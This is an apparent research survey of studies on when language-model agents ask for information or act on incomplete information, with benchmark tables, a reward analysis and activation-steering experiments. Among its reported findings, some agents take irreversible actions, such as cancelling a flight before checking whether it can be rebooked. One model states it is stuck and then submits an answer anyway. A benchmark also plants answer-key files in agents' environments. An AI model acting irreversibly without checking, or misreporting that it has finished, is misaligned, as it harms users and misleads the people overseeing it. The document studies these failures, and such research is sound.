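EIG(q) = H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

Here p is the probability that the true answer is yes, ε is the probability that the Spotter answers incorrectly, and H(x) is the entropy of an event with probability x. With ε = 0.1, a question yields 0.53 bits if p is 0.5 and 0.21 bits if p is 0.1. A question yields nothing if the Captain could already work out the answer.

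Questions that yielded no information made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's total and 14.6% of GPT-4o's, while people and GPT-5 rarely asked them. People and GPT-5 also asked only about eight questions per game and saved some for later. The weaker models used nearly all 15, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask them all at the start. Questions were free up to the limit, so the mistake was asking questions with known answers, not using all 15. Asking until the questions run out and then shooting looks like following a script. The redundant questions are harder to interpret, because a Captain may not have worked out what the earlier answers imply, as with the players who asked for late hints in the code-breaking game.

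Grand and colleagues also had a program choose the most informative of several questions that the model proposed. This nearly eliminated redundant questions but raised the weaker models' targeting score by only 0.02 to 0.03. The score combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and its maximum is 1. When the program also chose the shots and decided when to ask, Llama-4-Scout's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76, and its win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%. The weaker models therefore struggled mostly with using the answers, so their results are weak evidence about whether they were trying to find the ships. GPT-5 did not benefit significantly from help with its questions or its shots.

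### When reading removes an option

In the experiments so far, a needless request wastes points or one of a limited number of questions. Zhang tested agents in situations where information does harm. In 60 short stories, the agent can read records about the past and then travel back once to change something. Under one rule, reading only provides information, while under the other, the agent can no longer change any fact it has read. The two prompts differ only in the paragraph that explains the rule.

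In one story, a dance troupe can perform at a parade only if its golden dragon head was on the van and the troupe goes to the right gate. The agent can travel back, carry the head to the van and tell the troupe which gate to use. The head was on the van with probability 0.3. The city's notice names the east or west gate, each with probability 0.5. A photo taken after the van left shows whether the head was still in the hall.

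The agent needs the notice but not the photo, because it can carry the head to the van in any case. Under the harmful-reading rule, an agent that reads only the notice is certain to succeed. If it also reads the photo, its chance of success falls to 0.3, because there is a 0.7 probability that it sees the head still in the hall and can then no longer move it. An agent that reads nothing has to guess the gate and succeeds half the time.

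In 30 of the stories, the agent should leave one record unread when reading can do harm. Zhang calls this record the trap. Another 15 stories contain a record that the agent must read to do well and that locks nothing it needs to change. Five models played each story 12 times under each rule:

| Model | Read the trap when reading was harmless | Read the trap when reading could do harm | Read the trap with a note on each record naming what it locks | Read the necessary record in the other 15 stories |
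|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 4% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 12% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 0% | 89% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 81% | 83% |

An agent that read everything would read the trap every time. Haiku, Luna and Sonnet read it in 28 to 56% of games, while reading the necessary record in 89 to 99%. Of the 15 stories with a necessary record, 12 also had a harmful, unnecessary one, and these three models read a harmful record in only 9 to 24% of games across all 15. They were choosing which records to read, apparently by how useful the contents looked, and gave too little weight to what reading would prevent. Their nearly perfect play under the harmless rule is weaker evidence that they were choosing, because reading everything would have scored just as well there.

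The three models understood the rule. When the trap revealed something they needed to change and now couldn't, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change. Sonnet attempted it in 39% of such games, but only when no plan could succeed any more, and it nearly always noted that the attempt would fail. In a story about framing some scrolls, Haiku correctly estimated that acting at once would succeed with probability 0.6 and recognised that an unfavourable photo would make success impossible. It then read the photo, which cut its chance of success to 0.3, without comparing the two options.

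Zhang added one sentence to the rule as a reminder that "reading a record can make some changes impossible". This cut Luna's trap reads by a third and Haiku's and Sonnet's by half. With the same reminder under every record, trap-read rates fell to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. The models still had to identify the trap themselves, and they read the necessary record in at least 95% of games where a trap story also contained one. GPT-4o-mini did not improve with any of the reminders.

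A cached rule explains these results for Haiku, Luna and Sonnet better than a simple inability to plan. The reminder left all the planning to them, so an inability to plan does not explain the results. Finding out before acting is right in nearly every situation a model meets in training, so these models may do it by default and consider the harm only when something prompts them. DeepSeek Flash needed no prompting. The exact rates should not be taken too seriously, because rewording the stated rule raised Sonnet's by another 21 percentage points.

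### Hiding or replacing the task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, changed the goal instead. They took 400 moments from recorded runs in three text environments: ALFWorld (household chores), ScienceWorld (simple experiments) and WebShop (online shopping). They replaced the task description with "xxxx" but kept the history, the current observation and the available actions. They prompted the agent either to act or to ask the user a question. Five models each responded ten times to every moment.

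OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted without asking in 81.3% of responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Qwen3-8B did so in more than 91% in every environment. Acting was more common when the context suggested a next step. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe has an obvious next action, while one that has picked up the phone and gone nowhere still has to choose a destination. The table gives the share of responses in which each model acted, first where the context suggested a next step and then where it left a choice open:

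| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% / 29% | 60% / 2% | 100% / 89% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94% / 14% | 58% / 14% | 100% / 92% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98% / 58% | 96% / 88% | 98% / 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% / 77% | 97% / 88% | 99% / 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% / 95% | 96% / 92% | 96% / 88% |

This resembles response competition in apes, since the agents asked mainly when no action stood out. Neither kind of situation included a task.

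However, acting could be a reasonable inference. The recorded runs came from agents that had a real task, so a phone that someone has carried to a safe probably belongs there. Opening the safe is also easy to undo. This defence is less convincing for shopping. In WebShop, 920 of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 960 actions came with an explicit acknowledgement that the task was missing. A second model, used as a judge, classified all 920 as depending on details of the goal that DeepSeek did not have.

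In another experiment, Liu and colleagues removed only part of the task description. "Put a kettle in the shelf" became "kettle shelf", and some ScienceWorld tasks lost the rule for sorting the results into boxes. The agents could ask for the missing requirement, but 82% of 2,250 episodes contained no question. GPT-5.6-Sol never asked in ALFWorld, where its success rate fell only from 95% with the full description to 90%. In ScienceWorld it asked in 21% of episodes, but its success rate still fell from 84% to 52%. It asked more often where the missing words mattered more, as a goal-directed agent should, but still far too rarely.

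Replacing the task with a different one puts a new goal in the prompt, so the model has no reason to infer the goal from the history. Suppose an agent is on a product page and the recorded next action selects blue, but the task now calls for red. If the model still selects blue, it is following the context instead of the task. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned seven open models on recorded runs with complete task descriptions and measured how often the models repeated such unsuitable actions.

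Repetition increased during fine-tuning in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and environment. In ALFWorld, it rose from 0.6% to 14.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 6.0% to 55.0% for Ministral-8B. Part of the increase may come from models learning the required output format, because unreadable responses counted as non-repetitions. But the models had probably learned the format early on, and repetition still rose in 20 of the 21 combinations between the 20th and 800th training updates. Over the same period, the models' attention (the weight a model gives to each earlier token) generally shifted from the task description to the current observation.

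The imitation loss allows this because the preceding steps may already predict the recorded action well. Demonstrations that began by restating the task did not solve the problem either. In one case, Qwen3-8B, after training on them, correctly wrote that two phones should go in the safe, then put the one it was holding in a drawer. Reinforcement learning, which the researchers tried only on Qwen3-4B, also ended with more repetition than before.

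To counter this, they added a penalty to the training loss. Let L be the loss on the recorded response given the real task, and L′ the loss on the same response given a similar but different task. If the model uses the task description, L′ should be larger than L. The penalty applies when the ratio between them falls below its value at the start of training, L₀′/L₀:

penalty = max(0, log(L₀′/L₀) − log(L′/L))

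With this penalty, Qwen3-8B repeated fewer unsuitable actions, and its average success rate on unfamiliar kinds of tasks rose from 42.5% to 47.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore causes part of the insensitivity, and changing the loss can reduce it. The replacement experiment measured actions, not questions, but a model that ignores the task when choosing a colour is unlikely to consider it when deciding what to ask.

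### Which conditions the tests address

Each test bears on one or more of the three conditions for a goal-directed request:

| Test | What varied | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Price of asking, accuracy of the expert | What the answer could change |
| Ding and colleagues | Price of checks and searches | What the answer could change |
| *From Questions to Decisions* | Whether a hidden fact affects the best plan | What the answer could change |
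| *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* | Whether a test could improve the decision | What the answer could change |
| Grand and colleagues | Whether the answer follows from earlier ones | What the agent already knows |
| Zhang | Whether reading removes an option | What the answer could change |
| Liu and colleagues | Whether the task is present, damaged or different | The agent's goal |

The price of asking fits this scheme only loosely. An agent could meet all three conditions and still pay too much for answers, so ignoring the price mainly shows that it is not calculating net value. Ignoring the expert's accuracy is a more direct failure, because a less accurate expert's answer can improve the result less.

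The evidence about the role of the agent's own knowledge is the thinnest. In the study by You and colleagues, the seven models asked more often about questions on which they were less confident, but those questions also differed in topic, wording and difficulty, any of which could have been the cue. To separate the effect of knowledge from these cues, a test has to give the agent a missing fact, or take one away, while keeping the question the same.

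## Tests that change what the agent already knows

The staging-server agent could know the right machine's address from its context, such as a note or an earlier message, or from the model's training. An ideal experiment would vary both sources and keep everything else the same, including the wording of the request, the goal and the person who could answer.

An experimenter could do this with two copies of an open model. One copy would train on invented company documents that name the server a certain team uses, and the other on similar documents that leave the name out. Direct questions would confirm that only the first copy knows the answer. Both copies would then get the same job, once with a note that gives the address and once with an equally long note about something else. The explanations predict different behaviour:

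| Where the fact is | Help-seeking script | Rule that checks only the context | Goal-directed gathering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | Asks | Asks | Asks |
| In the context only | Asks | Acts | Acts |
| In the model's parameters only | Asks | Asks | Acts |
| In both | Asks | Acts | Acts |

Only the third row separates an agent that looks for an address in its context from one that uses everything it knows. Even in that row, an agent might ask for the address because companies replace their servers and its memory could be out of date. The experimenter would have to check that the model is confident its answer is still correct.

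Zavattari et al. partly tested the effect of context by changing only the workspace behind identically worded requests. Kang et al. and You et al. examined what models know from training, but neither study taught a model a missing answer and then repeated the same question. The experiments below also vary only what the agent can read or find.

### Removing facts from the context

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one change to the instruction, the tools or the environment. The agent should act in one version and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. The eight kinds of change include missing details in the instruction that the agent needs, broken tools and conflicting records.

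An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is never more than 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. These scores average over all eight kinds of change and treat a refusal the same as a question, so they only partly measure information requests.

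Some agents could detect a problem but did not check for it while the information could still change their decision. When a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, these agents cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported that the rebooking had failed.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed specific kinds of information, such as error messages or the expected behaviour, from bug reports. A coding agent that could not ask questions fixed 43.8% of the bugs with the full reports and 23.7% with the incomplete ones. In another experiment, a separate model could question a simulated user before the agent started work. The researchers called a question answerable if only the full report contained the answer, redundant if the incomplete report already contained it, and unanswerable if neither did.

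They then trained a small model to ask better questions. Its reward favoured questions that asked for information that tends to affect success, that a user could answer, and that did not repeat what the report already said. These criteria roughly match the three conditions for a goal-directed request. The trained model led to as many successful fixes as GPT-5, and asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. It could have done this with a cached rule, such as asking for the error message whenever the report had none, since error messages were most strongly associated with success. But its training shows that developers can reward each condition directly.

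### Obstacles that appear during the work

In both of those studies, many of the gaps were visible before the work began. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid facts that an agent mostly doesn't discover it needs until it has started. They modified 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks to give each three to five obstacles. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" leaves "quick" undefined, and a software specification requires the program to handle part of a version number "appropriately", although several ways of doing so make sense. In other tasks, two requirements contradict each other.

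The agent can question a simulated colleague. If a question targets one of the obstacles, the colleague supplies the missing fact. Otherwise, it replies only that the question is irrelevant. The agent cannot find these facts anywhere else, and reviewers rejected any that an experienced developer could guess, such as a standard port number.

In the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the obstacles when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the task description and the colleague. Its questions therefore depended on what it had found, which rules out a script that asks a standard set of questions at the start. The results are still consistent with a script triggered by cues in the database, such as a column with several similar neighbours.

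Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure they call Ask-F1. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacles that it asks about. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has four obstacles, and the agent asks five questions, three of which each target a different obstacle. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and Ask-F1 is 0.67. An agent that asked only one question, which targeted an obstacle, would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/4, for an Ask-F1 of 0.40. Asking too many questions also lowers the score. If a task has five obstacles and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions, its Ask-F1 is about 0.15.

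The next table gives results for the database tasks, then the software tasks. A model succeeds if at least one of three attempts passes.

| Model | Questions per task | Recall | Precision | Success with all facts supplied | Success when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 1.0 / 1.5 | 14% / 24% | 55% / 57% | 86% / 67% | 5% / 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7 / 1.8 | 23% / 27% | 54% / 52% | 86% / 67% | 17% / 1% |
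| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.6 / 2.7 | 59% / 36% | 36% / 48% | 89% / 85% | 35% / 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.5 / 4.7 | 61% / 35% | 54% / 26% | 91% / 69% | 39% / 9% |

All four models asked about too few obstacles, and the two GPT models hardly asked at all. A later model, GPT-5.5, did much better on the software tasks, with a recall of 55% and a success rate of 32%, but its success rate on the database tasks was only 27%. Models have advanced since then, so these rates are better evidence of how asking fails than of how often current agents fail.

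An agent can score low on precision even when its questions were needed. The simulated colleague rejects a question that is too broad, even if it concerns a real gap, and a question that covers two obstacles gets credit for only one. An agent that asked "how should I handle all the undefined terms?" would score badly here but could do well with a human colleague.

An automated analysis of more than 3,600 failed attempts found that the models failed in different ways. The GPT models usually continued with a mistaken belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 queried a column even though it had documentation stating that the column did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer. Trinh et al. report that it did this in 45% of the cases in which it pursued the wrong objective, but that figure covers only 20 database attempts in which Claude had no colleague to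 ask. When it did have one, the figure was 8 out of 20.

HiL-Bench also omits half of the comparison in the context design. It measures success with and without the needed facts, but counts questions only when those facts are missing. The results show that models often fail to ask when they need to, but not whether the same models would stop asking "how fast is quick?" if a file contained the definition.

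### Does training teach a general skill?

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. The model received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted an obstacle and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of obstacles it had found. The researchers trained separate versions on 120 database tasks and 120 software tasks, and tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind.

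In a task with four obstacles, finding a new one is worth 0.3 at once and 0.25 at the end. If a question has a probability p of finding one, asking changes the expected reward by

0.55p − 0.1(1 − p) = 0.65p − 0.1

This is positive when p is above about 15%, so the reward encourages the model to ask even when a question will probably miss. That threshold would be too low for a colleague whose time was very valuable.

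In their short account *HiL-Bench*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that training raised Ask-F1 by 28 points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model trained only on database tasks also improved on software tasks, and the one trained on software tasks improved on database tasks, though each improved less than it did on the kind of task it had trained on.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve, rather than a set of rules for each field. The transfer to the software tasks does exclude rules that depend on database vocabulary, because those tasks have different material and obstacles. A general ability to detect gaps would produce this result.

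A broader cached rule would also produce improvement on both sets of tasks. The two sets use the same tool for asking, the same three types of obstacle and the same standards for writing them, and every task contains at least three obstacles. A model could therefore improve on both sets by learning to ask for an exact value whenever an instruction contains a vague word such as "quick" or "appropriately". It could even improve by learning to use this tool several times per task, as long as it also learned to ask specific questions.

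The two readings predict different behavior on tasks that the researchers did not include. If the definition of "quick" were in a file the model had already read, a model that detects gaps would not ask about it, but one that reacts to vague words would. A task with no obstacles would test whether the model had learned to expect them. An obstacle without vague wording, such as two files that imply different dates, would test whether the model could find gaps that its rule did not cover. Without such tests, the cached rule is the more cautious reading, because training rewarded responding to the cues that both sets of tasks share.

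### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model may fail to ask because it has not noticed that information is missing, or because noticing does not change what it does. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate these causes by giving ten models the same 1,000 questions twice, once to judge whether each question was ambiguous and once just to answer it. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

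Most models correctly labelled 60 to 80% of the ambiguous questions, but when they had to answer them, they nearly always did so directly and asked a clarifying question about at most 5%. The models were older, and included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Labelling the ambiguous questions correctly doesn't by itself show that a model recognised the ambiguity, because a model that called every question ambiguous would also get them all right. Most of the models were noticeably worse on the clear questions, which they often called ambiguous too. GPT-4 had the opposite bias, labelling about 90% of the clear questions correctly but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones. A prompt that mentions ambiguity may also lead a model to look for it.

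Not asking can also be reasonable. A wrong guess about a film does little harm, and a user who meant another version can say so. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that acting and accepting a correction is often as good as asking. But the models didn't mention the ambiguity either. They could have named the version they had assumed, or listed the actresses, as people did with short lists in the experiments of Tsvilodub and colleagues.

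The models' behavior is harder to defend in the runs where they also received Wikipedia passages about the question. The passages raised their average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made their few clarifying questions even rarer. But the passages only added information about the films, not about which one the user meant, so the knowledge gap remained. The models seem to have been less likely to ask because an answer was available, much like the agents that opened the safe after losing their task description. The effect on asking was small in absolute terms, however, because even 5% of the ambiguous questions is only about 29.

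The model that Zavattari and colleagues examined made the reverse mistake, asking even though its activations represented the request as clear. In both cases, whether the model asked depended only loosely on whether it recognized a gap. The next section reports similar internal mismatches between needing a tool and calling it.

### Knowing that something is missing but not what

To ask a useful question, an agent must also work out which facts it lacks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced MT-InfoSeek, a set of 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. For most of these problems, the number of missing facts, k, is known exactly. It is the size of the smallest set of facts that is sure to determine the answer.

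Suppose an agent knows that an animal can swim and that it is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is always enough to identify it, but knowing only two of these facts is not, so k is 3. The agent may need only one question, though, because an animal with gills must be the shark. Huang and colleagues pair the same starting information with different correct answers, so a model cannot do well by always guessing the most likely animal.

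When logic problems had facts missing, the models claimed in only 0.6% of cases that nothing was missing. But when asked how many facts they needed, they were right less than half the time if the correct answer was two or more. When it was two, they answered too low about four times as often as too high.

Choosing the facts was harder. No model picked exactly the right set in more than 40% of the problems with two missing facts, or in more than 20% of those with three. Telling the models how many facts to choose helped only a little. The models could solve the same problems when given all the facts, so weak reasoning about the final answer does not explain the failures.

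An agent following a rule such as "if something is missing, ask" could produce this pattern, because the rule doesn't specify what to ask about. An agent seeking the right facts could also produce it if identifying them is too hard, as with the routing problems in which a model had to work out which unknown return time would change the plan. Ten candidate facts form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, and testing each set means working out whether every possible combination of values would settle the answer.

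The models' behavior after a bad question fits the second explanation better. In the logic problems with two or three missing facts, Huang and colleagues compared runs in which the first question was useful with runs in which only the second was. For 12 of 14 models, the shares of runs that ended with enough information were within five percentage points of each other. However, the comparison excludes runs in which the second question was also useless, so it shows that models can recover from a bad start, but not that they usually do.

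Models were also more likely to end up with enough information when their written reasoning before the first question mentioned more of the facts they needed. Merely noting that the problem was incomplete made almost no difference.

The order of the questions mattered in medical problems. For example, the right examination for pelvic pain depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the wrong order gave fewer correct answers, even when they eventually collected every necessary fact. A checklist of good questions would not be enough for such problems, because the value of each question depends on the earlier answers.

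### Questions about what the user has already said

In *PersonaCUABench*, 53% of the agents' questions were about a requirement the user had already stated. This looks like the over-asking a script would produce, but many of the questions may have been confirmations.

Confirming a known fact can be worthwhile when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose the engineer has named a server, but the agent thinks there is a 5% chance that it misunderstood. These are the same odds as when a log made one server 95% likely. If a wrong restart loses 10, restarting at once gains 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 10 = 4.25 on average. A reliable confirmation raises this to 5, so it is worth 0.75, which is less than the agent loses by asking. If a wrong restart loses 100, the confirmation is worth 5, because without it the agent should not restart anything. A confirmation may also give the agent permission to act.

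Some of the benchmark's results support this explanation. On tasks that required an action, such as sending an offer or booking a room, agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the result first, mostly to get confirmation. They asked in 16% of the runs where the user told them to go ahead. These confirmations are harmless, but they are weak evidence of goal-directed gathering, because the user had more or less told the agent to ask.

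The agents also asked questions more often when their actions had consequences than when information was missing. Users left out more of their requirements on tasks that involved finding information than on tasks that required an action, but only two of the nine models asked a question in more than 5% of the information runs. These were GPT-6 Astra, which asked in 23% of the information runs and 54% of the action runs, and Claude Opus 5.5, which asked in 12% and 49%. An agent that asked mainly to fill gaps would have asked more on the information tasks.

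The 23% of questions that were unrelated to any requirement cannot be justified as attempts to confirm one. The 53% figure is also uncertain, because a language model decided whether the user had already stated each requirement. Two human annotators agreed with such decisions in 85% and 88% of cases, but most requirements counted as stated, so much of this agreement could be due to chance.

An experimenter could separate confirmations from scripted questions by changing how easily the user can undo the action. Confirmations should become rarer when a mistake is easy to correct, come shortly before the step that is hard to undo, and stop once the user has answered. A script triggered by the word "send" would produce the same question for a draft as for a signed contract.

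### What agents do with the answers

If an agent asks because a decision depends on the answer, it should decide differently after different answers. That difference is evidence separate from the request itself. A script can explain why the agent asked "which one?", but it would need an addition to explain why the agent restarted the second server after one reply and would have restarted the first after the opposite reply.

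Whether an agent uses an answer is not conclusive evidence of why it asked. A script could include following the reply, and an agent that really needs an answer could be too weak to use it. Ignoring an answer is usually stronger evidence than using one. Suppose a goal-directed agent uses 90% of the answers it gets and a scripted one uses 60%. Each answer used then multiplies the odds in favour of goal-directed gathering by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, while each answer ignored divides them by 0.4/0.1 = 4. For a weak model, the two rates are closer together, so neither observation is strong evidence.

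An agent's final success is a poor measure of whether it used an answer it received. Huang and colleagues note that on an existing medical test, a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60 to 70% of cases right from the incomplete description alone. They therefore record separately whether the facts a model collected were enough to determine the correct solution. They also gave different models the same completed list of questions and answers from a guessing game and asked each to name the hidden object. Stronger models identified it more often. An agent can ask good questions and still fail because it doesn't combine the answers well.

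The training experiment in HiL-Bench gives some positive evidence. The reward counted the obstacles the model asked about but not whether it completed the task, so the model could have earned the full reward while ignoring every reply. The model's success rate nevertheless rose along with its Ask-F1, so it must have used at least some of the extra answers, even though this training didn't reward it for doing so. It may have learned to use answers in earlier training, since following a user's instructions is a large part of any assistant's training.

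Agents in *PersonaCUABench* made less use of what they learned. When an agent asked about a requirement the user had left out, it met that requirement in 14 of 20 cases on action tasks but in only 10 of 33 on information tasks. Agents met the same requirements on information tasks 61% of the time when the original request stated them. In another run, GPT-6 Astra had to ask at least one question before acting, and its average score for simulated users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference well within the margin of error.

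When GPT-6 Astra had to ask about complete instructions for actions, its success rate fell from 58% to 47%. The simulated users were partly responsible, because 78% of their answers added details that were not in the task. In the five cases that went from success to failure, the user had invented a condition, such as a different year, and the agent had followed it. A score that measured only success would have penalized the agent for using the answer.

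A stricter experiment would keep the question the same and vary the reply. When the agent asks "which one do you mean?", the engineer could name the first server, name the second, or say that the job is no longer needed. An agent that uses the answer should do something different in each case. The experimenter could also set up the task so that the answer matters only when the agent writes a log entry ten steps later, to test whether it still affects what the agent does.

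In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents use valuable information they come across without asking for it. They placed complete solutions in the environments of three existing benchmarks. In the terminal and software tasks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks with simulated apps, it was a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

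| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent saw that the solution existed | Runs in which it opened or called the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The agents might have ignored the solution because they suspected a trap. A language model checked for this by reading what two of the agents wrote in the three turns after each time the solution appeared. It found no case of an agent rejecting the solution out of suspicion, and in the software tasks more than 96% of the runs that ignored the solution never mentioned it. An agent could still have avoided the solution without writing down why, perhaps because many people would regard using an answer key as cheating. But more reasoning made the agents more likely to open the file. On Terminal-Bench, the rate for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, rose from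 11% with little reasoning to 37% with a lot, which is hard to explain if careful thought led it to avoid the file.

Inability doesn't explain the results either. The same model completed 56% of the terminal tasks when the solution was in the folder, and 82% when the prompt told it to find and run the file. Its use of the file rose from 37% to 53% of runs when a message, sent as the file first appeared, asked it to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant.

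The experiment tests whether an agent notices an unexpected change in its knowledge. Most agents continued with the next step of their plan. Giving them a dedicated tool for editing files made them even less likely to open the solution, perhaps because the tool suggested an obvious next step. The solutions were not answers to the agents' own questions, so the experiment does not show that agents ignore information they ask for. A file name in a long listing is also easier to overlook than a reply from a colleague.

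Engländer and colleagues suspect the cause is training on expert demonstrations in which every observation fits the expert's plan. The learner sees many examples of looking something up and using it, but none of changing the plan after a surprise. This is close to the imitation gap, in which experts who already know what to do never demonstrate a search. The researchers tried three ways of adding such surprises or more curious behaviour to the training data, including files that disappeared and came back mid-task, but none made the agents more likely to use the solutions.

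## What internal activations and stated reasons show

Some agents recognise that information is missing but don't ask for it. In Su and Cardie's tests, for example, models labelled questions ambiguous and then answered them directly. Other agents ask when nothing is missing. Either failure could mean that the model's representation of a knowledge gap has no effect on whether it asks. Behaviour alone can't settle this, but activations allow a more direct test. If the staging-server agent asks because it represents the machine as unknown, changing that representation without changing the prompt should change whether it asks.

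### Steering needless questions in five models

Zavattari and colleagues ran this test on needless questions. Their agent reads an instruction such as "Ship the Sam draft now" and a list of three items, then replies in one line with an action or a question. Paired instructions have identical wording, so a probe cannot use phrasing to separate ambiguous instructions from clear ones.

The asking probe predicts whether the model is about to ask. Both this probe and the ambiguity probe use the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its reply. The researchers trained the asking probe only on clear requests, so it could not succeed merely by detecting ambiguity.

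They then steered the models along the asking probe's direction. Let m_ask and m_act be the average positions along this direction when the model asked and when it acted. Mild steering moved the activation to m_act. Strong steering moved it to

2m_act − m_ask

which lies beyond m_act by the full distance between the two averages. The table shows how many needless questions turned into actions:

| Model | Depth of the steered layer | Needless questions tested | Mild steering | Strong steering |
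|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% | 74 | 20% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 81% | 76 | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66% | 79 | 20% | 72% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 55% | 81 | 16% | 95% |
| Phi-4 | 55% | 24 | 75% | 100% |

Random directions changed no decisions at these layers, but the researchers tested them only with mild steering, so they are comparable only with the mild column. Strong steering also pushes the activations past the values typical when the model acts. The strong-steering results show that this direction can control the decision, but not that ordinary variation along it explains most of the model's questions.

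After strong steering, Qwen acted on the right item in 95% of cases, and Gemma did so in all 65 cases where steering changed its full reply. So the models already had the information they needed to act.

A negative score on the ambiguity probe means that the model represents the request as clear. On clear requests, Qwen's average score was negative both when it asked (−2.22) and when it acted (−2.65). Gemma, OLMo-3 and Mistral-Nemo showed the same pattern. Steering the ambiguity reading further towards "clear" removed almost none of Qwen's questions and none of Gemma's 76. Steering it towards "ambiguous" where the models had acted produced no questions in 13 cases for Qwen and one question in 12 cases for Gemma. With samples this small, the true rates could be as high as 23% and 35%. The researchers did not steer the ambiguity reading in the other three models, so the finding that it has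 almost no effect comes from two of the five models.

A program outside the model could still use the reading. It steered Qwen towards acting whenever the ambiguity probe read "clear" and the asking probe predicted a question. In three runs of 200 new requests, this cut failures from between 86 and 95 to between 16 and 24, and suppressed only two to four of about 93 justified questions. Instructing Qwen not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run, sometimes slightly and sometimes clearly. Qwen therefore had accurate information about ambiguity when it decided whether to ask, but made little use of it.

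Phi-4 asked on only 36% of clear requests, compared with 84 to 90% for the other four models, and its average ambiguity score was −12 when it asked and −41 when it acted. It seems to have asked mainly when it registered a clear request as less clear, which would make its needless questions errors in detecting ambiguity. Detecting ambiguity more accurately might then help Phi-4, while the other models already classify the request correctly. However, this contrast rests on one model and on a correlation, since nobody steered Phi-4's ambiguity reading.

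The study could include only models that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests, because the probes needed examples of both. Five of thirteen candidate families qualified. Three others asked on all 100 clear requests, and one of these, OLMo-2-1B, also repeated its question every time after receiving the answer. Two almost never asked when they should have, and three could not keep to the reply format. The five models studied are small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and choosing among three items is a toy task. The results are therefore weak evidence about large agents, which asked too rarely in many of the tests described earlier.

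Failing to change behaviour by steering is also weaker evidence than succeeding. A probe finds a direction that carries some information, but the model may not use that direction. Suppose the activations hold two copies of the number of matching drafts, and later layers use the noisier one. The probe would rely mostly on the cleaner copy, and steering that copy would change nothing, even though the decision depends on the number of drafts. The model may also have used the number at an earlier layer or token. Qwen did ask somewhat more often on ambiguous requests (92 to 95%) than on clear ones (about 84%). The wording was the same, so the items on the list must have influenced its decision somehow.

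### Imitation or trained caution

A help-seeking script would explain why the ambiguity reading has so little effect. If only the word "ship" and a list of drafts trigger the script, then the number of matching drafts doesn't affect whether the model asks for help, however accurately the model represents that number.

But training for caution could also disconnect an assistant's questions from its ambiguity reading. If raters penalized it severely for sending the wrong draft and hardly at all for asking a needless question, reinforcement learning would make questions more likely before every send. Unless the ratings distinguished clear requests from ambiguous ones, they would not train the model to link its questions to that reading. This policy would also count as a script, because it asks regardless of what the agent knows, but it need not come from imitation.

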